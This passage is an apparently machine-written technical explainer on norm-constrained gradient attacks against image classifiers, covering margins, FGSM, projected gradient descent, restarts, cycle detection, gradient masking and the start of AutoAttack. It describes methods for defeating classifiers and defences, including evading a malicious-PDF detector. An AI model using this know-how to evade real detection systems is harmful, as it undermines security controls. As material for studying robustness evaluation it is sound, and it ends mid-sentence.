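# Norm-constrained gradient attacks and the distance to the decision boundary

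## Decision boundaries, margins and perturbation size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph as a panda but may give another label to a copy that looks identical to a person. Norm-constrained gradient attacks are algorithms that search for such alterations by following the gradient of the model's output, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. They limit or minimise the size of the alteration, which they measure with a norm (a rule that assigns a length to a list of numbers). Researchers use these attacks to test whether a classifier withstands alterations up to a given size, and to estimate how far an input lies from the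 nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. An attack that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for the other.

Two groups discovered the effect independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past a detector (*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, 2013; online edition 2017). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that hardly perceptible changes to photographs made deep networks misclassify them (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). Attacks on simpler classifiers are older. Biggio and Roli trace the field back to 2004 and to spam filters that a few changed words could defeat (*Wild Patterns*, 2017).

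### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these scores are called logits. The softmax function then converts them into positive numbers that add up to one and can serve as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the logits alone determine the predicted class.

The logit margin of an input is the score of its true class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the true class scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the logit margin is 2. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses the negative of this margin as a loss and counts a tie as an error.

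*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes share the highest score. The logit margin is zero only on the part of the boundary that borders the true class's region. An input at which two wrong classes tie for the highest score is also on the boundary, but its logit margin is negative.

The margin, as distinct from the logit margin, is a distance between inputs. Ding and colleagues define it as the length, in a stated norm, of the smallest change δ for which the classifier errs on x + δ. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has a margin of zero. A confident classifier can have very small margins, because multiplying every logit by ten makes each logit margin ten times larger without moving the decision boundary or changing any margin.

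### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the l0, l2 and l-infinity measures of a perturbation's size; l1 is also common. A two-pixel image, with a perturbation such as δ = (0.3, −0.4), is enough to picture all four. Mathematicians call the set of points within a given distance of the original image a ball, whatever its shape.

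- l0 counts the entries that changed, here 2. With a limit of one changed pixel, the reachable points form a cross: two lines through the original image, parallel to the axes. The limit puts no cap on how far that one pixel moves. (Strictly, l0 is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves the count as it was.)
- l1 adds up the absolute changes, here 0.7. Its ball is a diamond, a square standing on one corner, and with three pixels an octahedron.
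- l2 is ordinary straight-line distance, here 0.5. Its ball is a disc, or with three pixels a solid sphere.
- l-infinity is the largest single change, here 0.4. Its ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, or with three pixels a cube.

At the same radius, the l1 diamond fits inside the l2 disc, which fits inside the l-infinity square, so the l-infinity limit is the most permissive of the three. Attacks under l2 and l-infinity limits usually change every pixel slightly, which Biggio and Roli compare to blurring, whereas l1 attacks change a few pixels strongly and produce something like salt-and-pepper noise. Carlini and Wagner caution that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

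Most experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, also in ten classes. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, and they require the perturbed image to stay within that range.

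The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size an attack may use. On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, about 0.031, so every colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all 3,072 values move by the full amount, the l2 size of the change is about 1.74, so a budget means little unless its norm is given. Ordinary networks can fail at perturbations well below 8/255. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step out of 255.

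No theory determines the value of ε. Ding and colleagues call the usual choice arbitrary because it depends on an assumption that people cannot see changes of that size, and they cite evidence that some common values do allow visible changes. A wider objection is that real attackers need not stay within any norm bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts this objection but defends the norm-limited setting because it is precise enough to study and because a model that fails under small norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

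### Two optimisation problems

Gradient attacks assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the whole model, including its trained weights, and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker has less access and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

With white-box access, an attacker who starts from an input x with true class y can pose either of two problems.

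| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | the δ with the highest loss at x + δ | the δ with the smallest size ‖δ‖ |
| Condition | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the logit margin at x + δ is zero or negative |
| Attacker chooses | the norm, the loss and ε | the norm |
| Exact solution gives | the worst loss within ε | the margin of x |

Both problems also require x + δ to be a valid image. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class.

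In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the closest image with a different label, a minimum-norm problem that they solved approximately. The same year, Biggio and colleagues capped the distance and pushed the detector's score as far towards "legitimate" as the cap allowed, because a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the detection threshold a little. Biggio and Roli later called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They considered small perturbations suitable for studying a model's sensitivity, but thought its security should be tested with high-confidence errors within a distance budget.

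Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks are difficult to compute for different reasons, as Zhang, Chang and colleagues explain in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019). A fixed-budget attack has a complicated objective but a simple constraint. When a step makes the perturbation too large, the attack can project it onto the nearest perturbation within the budget, which in l-infinity only means clipping each entry to between −ε and ε. A minimum-norm attack has a simple objective, the size of δ, but must end at an input that the classifier gets wrong, and for a neural network no formula describes the shape of the set of such inputs. Zhang and colleagues considered the fixed-budget problem well resolved at the time and the minimum-norm problem much harder.

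A perfect solver for either problem would determine whether any perturbation within ε causes an error, provided the fixed-budget attack uses the negative logit margin as its loss. With cross-entropy as the loss, even a perfect solver can miss an error. Suppose one perturbation within the budget gives the true class a probability of 0.34 and two other classes 0.33 each, while another gives the true class 0.45 and a single other class 0.55. The first has the higher cross-entropy, although only the second causes an error.

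The more common problem is overshoot, the amount by which a successful perturbation exceeds the smallest one that would have succeeded. The loss usually keeps rising past the decision boundary, so a fixed-budget attack tends to use its whole budget.

### Why attacks bound the margin from one side only

The margin is the minimum size over all successful perturbations, so the size of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the margin. If an attack makes a classifier err with an l2 change of 0.8, the l2 margin is at most 0.8, no matter how weak the attack is. A researcher can therefore run several attacks on the same image and keep the smallest successful perturbation, which gives the tightest of these bounds.

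A failed attack gives no bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It may have failed because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the search missed the ones that do. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of them. Using noise as the attack would therefore have greatly overestimated the margins.

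Better searches have also made models look more robust than they were. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Biggio and colleagues met an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but gradient attacks fail because the gradients carry no useful information. Their neural-network PDF detectors at first looked much more robust than the other models, but the scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, many more malicious files evaded detection. Only a proof can rule out adversarial examples,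 because attacks cannot give a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attack can perturb them by up to ε. A robustness curve plots this share against ε. With a perfect attack, the curve's height at ε would be the share of inputs whose margin exceeds ε, so the curve would give the full distribution of margins. A real attack can miss some errors, so its curve lies on or above the true one.

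### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two classes, both problems have exact solutions. Let the score be g(x) = w · x + b, with weights w and bias b, where a positive score means the classifier predicts the true class. The score is the difference between the two class logits, which is the logit margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, so the classifier errs once g(x) + w · δ falls to zero.

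How far can a perturbation of a given size move the score? Hölder's inequality gives the limit:

|w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. An error requires |w · δ| to be at least g(x), so ‖δ‖p must be at least g(x) / ‖w‖q. *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020) shows that some δ attains this bound for l2 and l-infinity. The margin is therefore the score divided by the dual norm of the weights.

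Take weights (3, −4), bias 1 and the input (2, 1). The score is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of the weights | Margin | Smallest successful δ | Lowest score within a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | (0, 0.75) | 1 |
| l2 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (−0.36, 0.48) | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | 7 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | (−3/7, 3/7) | −0.5 |

For the same classifier and input, a budget of 0.5 is enough to cross the boundary in l-infinity but not in l2 or l1. In l2, the best perturbation points directly opposite the weight vector. In l-infinity, it changes every coordinate by the same amount, and only the sign of each weight matters. In l1, it changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. Biggio and colleagues saw this l1 pattern in their PDF detector, where attacks on a linear model kept adding one keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. Five to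 ten additions were nearly always enough.

The example also shows overshoot. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the fixed-budget solution is (−0.5, 0.5), about 17% larger than necessary. With a budget of 2, it is (−2, 2) and the score falls to −11, while the margin is still 3/7. The best direction here is the same at every budget, so an attacker could recover the margin exactly by scaling the perturbation down. When the boundary is curved, the best direction can change with the budget, so scaling down may not recover the margin.

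The l-infinity row shows why tiny changes to many inputs can have a large effect. MIT lecture notes give the largest possible shift in a linear score as ε‖w‖₁, a sum over all the inputs. If each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.1, the worst perturbation moves the score by 7.84, whereas changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by about 0.28. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they too are largely linear.

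In a linear classifier with more than two classes, a flat boundary separates the true class from each of the other classes, and the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is the one that reaches the nearest boundary, as *DeepFool* (2015) describes. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. If the true class leads one class by 2 points and the difference between their weights has an l2 norm of 1, the distance to that boundary is 2/1 = 2. If it leads another class by 3 points and the norm is 5, the distance is 3/5 = 0.6.

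For a neural network, the gradient replaces the weights in the formula. Because the gradient changes from one input to the next, the formula gives only a local estimate of the distance, and Zhang and colleagues warn that perturbations found through such linear approximations can be far from the smallest. Attacks on networks therefore usually take many short steps and compute a new gradient at each one.

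## Projected gradient descent: the highest loss within a fixed distance

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack within a fixed distance of the input. It takes many small steps that raise the loss, with a projection after each one. It developed from an attack that takes a single step and needs less compute.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the single-step attack by treating the loss as linear around the input:

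L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, not the network's weights. Since L(x) does not depend on δ, the best perturbation under this approximation is the one with the largest ∇L(x) · δ. That is the linear case again, with the gradient in place of the weights, so under an l-infinity budget every pixel value moves by ε and only the signs of the gradient matter:

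δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖∇L(x)‖₁.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss always rises as the linear score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% after an FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The method worked almost as well on neural networks, which are not linear. With the same ε, a maxout network (a network built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

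An attack can succeed even with a poor estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) attacked 1,000 ImageNet images using the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates and random signs for the rest. A single step with ε = 0.05 caused errors on more than 60% of the images.

FGSM's weakness is that the gradient at the original image may no longer show how to increase the loss by the end of a long step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against the Inception v3 network. The smallest values of ε halved its accuracy, but raising ε to 32 of the 255 brightness levels made little further difference. Accuracy came close to zero only at ε = 128, when the perturbation made the images unrecognisable to people.

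### From one step to many

Kurakin and colleagues therefore introduced the basic iterative method, which takes small FGSM steps and computes a new gradient before each one. In their experiments, each step changed every pixel value by 1 of its 255 levels. The method then clipped the result to respect both the budget and the valid range. If a pixel had the value X in the original image and X′ after the step, its clipped value was

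min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′)).

They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget. For ε = 8, this gives 10 steps. The iterative method beat FGSM at budgets below about 48, and its finer perturbations left the images recognisable. Larger budgets brought no further gain. A targeted version, which stepped towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, caused errors on most images even at fairly small budgets.

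Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the method as projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints. The word "descent" refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. They started each run from a random point within the budget, instead of from the original image. The update is

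x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · s(∇L(x(t))) ),

where α is the step size, s converts the gradient into a direction of unit length, and Π projects the result back onto the allowed set. In pseudocode, with several restarts:

```
best ← none
for each restart:
    δ ← random perturbation within the budget
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    for each step:
        v ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
        δ ← δ + α · s(v)
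        δ ← project δ onto the budget ε
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
        if the classifier errs on x + δ
           and the loss is the highest so far:
               best ← δ
return best
```

The attack fails if it finds no adversarial example within the allowed distance ε. Its steps together must be long enough to cross the ball of radius ε. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 or 20 steps of 2 brightness levels each, with ε set to 8 levels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes 20 steps of ε/4 each as a typical current setting.

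### Steps and projections in each norm

Sign steps suit an l-infinity budget. For other norms, Ilyas and colleagues' general rule is to choose, among all steps of unit length in the attack's norm, the one with the largest inner product with the gradient. Each step therefore solves the linearised problem again, with α as its budget. The table shows the step for a gradient of (3, −4) with α = 0.5, and the projection of a perturbation (0.9, −0.5) onto a budget of 0.6.

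| Norm | Steepest step | Example | Projection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | the sign of every entry | (0.5, −0.5) | clip each entry to between −ε and ε | (0.6, −0.5) |
| l2 | the gradient divided by its l2 length | (0.3, −0.4) | scale the whole perturbation down to length ε | (0.52, −0.29) |
| l1 | the sign of the largest entry only | (0, −0.5) | shrink all entries by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their sizes add up to ε | (0.5, −0.1) |

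The l1 step changes one pixel value at a time, which is slow when an image has 3,072 of them. Earlier l1 attacks changed the values with the several largest gradient entries at once, mainly for speed. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, gave a better reason, which is that pixel values must stay within a valid range. A value that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, so the steepest valid step changes the most influential value as far as the range allows, then moves on to the next. They calculated that, for an image with random pixel values and the usual l1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, such a step changes more than 24 values on average.

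The valid pixel range also complicates projection, but in l-infinity the budget and the range both restrict each pixel separately, so clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest allowed point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that the clipping operation is exactly this projection.

In l1, projecting and then clipping can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose a two-pixel image is (0.9, 0.5), a step has produced the perturbation (0.6, 0.5), and the budget is 0.6. Projecting onto the l1 ball gives (0.35, 0.25), and clipping the first pixel to 1 leaves (0.1, 0.25), which uses only 0.35 of the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.5), which uses all of it. Croce and Hein showed that computing this exact projection takes about as long as projecting onto the l1 ball alone. Using it improved almost every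 l1 attack they tried on two CIFAR-10 models.

### A worked example

A small example shows how PGD works and why the starting point matters. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class's score exceeds the other's by 1 − x₁ − x₂². The input is the origin, the l2 budget is 0.9, and the coordinates are not restricted to a valid range. The classifier gets the origin right, with a margin of 1.

The decision boundary is the curve x₁ + x₂² = 1. It crosses the horizontal axis at (1, 0), 1 unit from the origin, but comes closer on either side. The points nearest the origin are (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), so the margin is √0.75, or about 0.87. A budget of 0.9 is therefore just enough to cause an error.

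The loss here is the negative score, and its gradient is (1, 2x₂). Cross-entropy would give the same steps, because with two classes its gradient points in the same direction and PGD discards the length.

If PGD starts exactly at the origin, the first gradient is (1, 0). The second entry of the gradient is zero all along the horizontal axis, so every step stays on that axis. The attack reaches (0.9, 0) and stays there, because each further step leaves the ball and the projection brings it back. The score at (0.9, 0) is 0.1, so the classifier is still correct and the attack fails, even though an adversarial example exists within the budget.

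Now suppose the attack starts at (0, 0.1) with a step size of 0.3. The gradient there is (1, 0.2), with length 1.02, so the first step adds (0.294, 0.059). The third step reaches (0.85, 0.38), which is 0.93 from the origin, and the projection scales it back to (0.82, 0.37).

| After step | x₁ | x₂ | Distance from the origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
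| 2 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 | −0.06 |

From the third step on, the attack moves along the edge of the disc. It causes an error at the seventh step and keeps moving towards (0.5, 0.75), which has the highest loss in the upper half of the disc. The gradient there is (1, 1.5), which points straight away from the origin, so projection returns each step to the same point.

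The gradient at (0.9, 0) also points directly away from the origin, but the loss there is lower than at neighbouring points on the edge. An attack that starts anywhere off the axis therefore drifts away from it, and a random start almost never falls exactly on the axis. But the drift can be slow. An attack from (0, 0.001) still has a score of about 0.10 after 20 steps and needs more to succeed.

### Where the result lies

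In the example, PGD succeeded with a perturbation of length 0.9, about 4% longer than the margin of 0.87. The excess is this small only because the budget happened to be close to the margin. With a budget of 2, the point with the highest loss is (0.5, 1.94), where the score is −3.25. That perturbation is 2.3 times as long as necessary and points in a different direction from the smallest successful one.

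Nothing in the update makes PGD stop at the decision boundary. With two classes, cross-entropy is 0.69 on the boundary, where both have a probability of one half, and 4.6 where the true class has a probability of 1%. Measured against the logit margin, the loss rises about twice as fast far beyond the boundary as it does on it. The attack therefore continues until it uses up its distance budget or reaches a local maximum inside the ball. *AttackBench* (2024) describes fixed-budget attacks as maximising confidence in a wrong class, and *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) says their results typically lie at the edge of the allowed set.

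In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 against a network trained to withstand attacks, with an l-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels. The perturbations lay mostly at corners of the ball, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full 8 levels. They found similar results on ImageNet. The linearised problem explains this pattern because its solution is always at a corner.

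A perturbation reaches the edge of the l-infinity ball when at least one pixel value changes by ε, and a corner only when all of them do. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each is changed by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε, the chance that at least one change exceeds 99.9% of ε in size is about 95%, so a random start is usually almost at the edge before the first step.

The size of a PGD perturbation thus depends more on the chosen budget ε than on the image. If an image has an l-infinity margin of 1/255 and the budget is 8/255, a typical PGD perturbation is eight times larger than needed to reach the decision boundary. The perturbed image lies near the boundary only if the margin is close to ε, so the perturbation's size is often a very loose upper bound on the margin.

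Stopping at the first error gives a somewhat tighter bound on the margin, but the step size limits its precision. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with steps of ε/4, starting from the unperturbed image. The median number of steps before an error was three, enough to change a pixel by at most three quarters of ε. Three widely used attack libraries do not check for errors along the way, so they always run all the steps. The fast minimum-norm attack, from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), instead adjusts the budget during the run to approach the boundary.

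### Random restarts and what their losses imply

A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget, so PGD may end at a different one depending on where it starts. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues first ran PGD from 20 random points around the same image. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final values were similar, especially on CIFAR-10.

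They then took five images from each collection and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each image. The final losses formed narrow clusters without outliers for both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, although the latter had much lower losses.

The runs found more than one maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a single FGSM step cannot do.

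Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks, which is why they trained networks on PGD examples. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

Similar losses do not guarantee similar outcomes, however. If the final losses for an image cluster near the level at which the classifier starts to err, some runs will succeed and others will fail. The same paper's MNIST results show that this happens. For a network trained on PGD examples, which got 98.8% of unperturbed images right, robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.3 depended on both the number of steps and the number of starts:

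| Steps per run | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The same network reached 95.6% against FGSM. Increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps and by 2.5 points with 100, so a single run missed an error that another run found for a few images in every hundred. Extra steps mattered more on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

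Ten images are also little evidence for a claim about neural networks in general, and the claim does not hold for some networks. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined two training methods: clean logit pairing, which keeps a network's logits similar across images, and logit squeezing, which keeps them small. Both made the loss surface harder for gradient attacks to climb without making the networks robust. PGD with its default settings made the networks look more robust than they were, and finding the adversarial examples took many restarts and a search over PGD's settings.

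### Cycles and early stopping

Most of PGD's computation goes to failed runs. An attack can stop as soon as it causes an error, but one that never does runs for every allowed step, and Doldo and colleagues cite long-standing advice to allow 1,000 or more. They found that many failed runs start repeating themselves long before the last step.

Suppose the loss is highest at (2, 0.1) and falls with distance from that point, and PGD starts at the origin with an l-infinity budget of 1 and sign steps of 0.25. The first coordinate climbs to 1 and stays there, because projection undoes every further step. The second overshoots 0.1 by stepping to 0.25, steps back to 0, and keeps repeating these two moves. PGD therefore ends up alternating between (1, 0) and (1, 0.25), although the highest loss within the budget is at (1, 0.1). Smaller steps would bring it closer. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation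 with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* points out that PGD with sign steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, where every local optimum is global.

Doldo and colleagues based a stopping rule on this weakness. With a fixed step size and no memory of earlier gradients, each perturbation depends only on the one before, so if a perturbation recurs, the same sequence will follow it again. The run would have stopped if any perturbation in that sequence had caused an error, so continuing cannot change the result. Their version of PGD stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops when one repeats. All the cycles they observed were at the edge of the ball. Many alternated between two points, but cycles of four or more points were common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

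Cycle detection did not change robust accuracy for any of the 12 networks tested from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models trained to resist attacks. The tests used at most 1,000 steps per image and a step size of ε/4.

| Image collection | l-infinity budget | Networks | Reduction in total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 5 | 90–92% for four, 42% for one |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 4 | 96% for two, under 2% for two |
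| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3 | 95–96% for two, 46% for one |

In the comparison, ordinary PGD also stopped at the first error, so the savings came from images that it failed to attack. For most of the networks, running time fell by nearly as much as the number of steps. On the two CIFAR-100 networks that rarely produced cycles, checking for them made the attack up to 2% slower. The savings also depend on the step limit, but with at most 100 steps per image, attacks on several networks still needed 20–60% fewer steps.

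An attacker can use the saved steps for new random starts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR networks with a limit of 500 steps per image, and robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 points. Cycle detection alone doesn't make PGD stronger or weaker, so PGD still misses the same adversarial examples. RobustBench's published results come from a combination of attacks that takes more computation. PGD's robust accuracies were within 1 point of those results for four of the five ImageNet networks, but the differences reached 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed such failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and built AutoAttack to fix them.

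## AutoAttack: repairing the failures of projected gradient descent

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, to catch PGD's failures without tuning by the user. Some of those failures come from the step size or the loss, and others from gradient masking in the network.

### The step size

A PGD user has to choose the step size in advance, and no value suits every network. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four networks trained on adversarial examples, with seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at the smallest sizes, which gave no better results in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

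In a wider comparison, the best step size varied from network to network. Steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball, did much worse than shorter ones on most networks but did best on a few. Croce and Hein think those few networks had misleading gradients, so PGD with such large steps worked as a kind of informed random search.

### A gradient that rounds to zero

If the network assigns probability pᵢ to class i and the true class is y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

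∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and z stands for the logits. When the network is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant shows that this has little to do with robustness. Suppose there are two classes, and the true class has logit 2 and the other has logit 0.

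| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Probability of the wrong class | Length of the gradient, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |

The scaling doesn't change any margin. Because PGD discards the gradient's length, it would take the same steps on all three networks in exact arithmetic. But most software stores these numbers in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. With the logits multiplied by 100, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack never leaves its starting point.

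Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues released in 2019. The network classifies 81.3% of unperturbed images correctly. Even Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD only reduced this accuracy to 79.7% when it used cross-entropy, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's accuracy under attack.

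### Defences that mask their gradients

Very large logits are one cause of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They found three mechanisms and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients arise when a network contains an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real network forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation for that operation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
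- Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop, to clean up each image before classifying it. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

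Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of them completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, trained networks on adversarial examples, and their claims held up.

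One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The defence's designers built an attack to deal with this. At an l-infinity budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, it left 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with training on adversarial examples. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Training on adversarial examples without the encoding gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explained that the network had been trained against a weak attack and was not robust to a stronger one.

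Another defence randomly rescales and pads each image. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over those choices reduced accuracy to 0%.

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already contained a clue. Adversarial examples made on a different network, without any gradients from the defended one, had reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list five such warning signs:

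- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

Athalye and colleagues had to adapt their attacks to each defence by hand. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run unchanged on a new network, and began by repairing PGD.

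### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε to explore the whole ball, then shortens its steps when progress stalls. Each update has two parts:

z = Π( x(t) + η · s(∇L(x(t))) )

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + 0.75 (z − x(t)) + 0.25 (x(t) − x(t−1)) )

The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second moves the image three quarters of the way along that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum term keeps the long early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

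At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD decides whether to halve η. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

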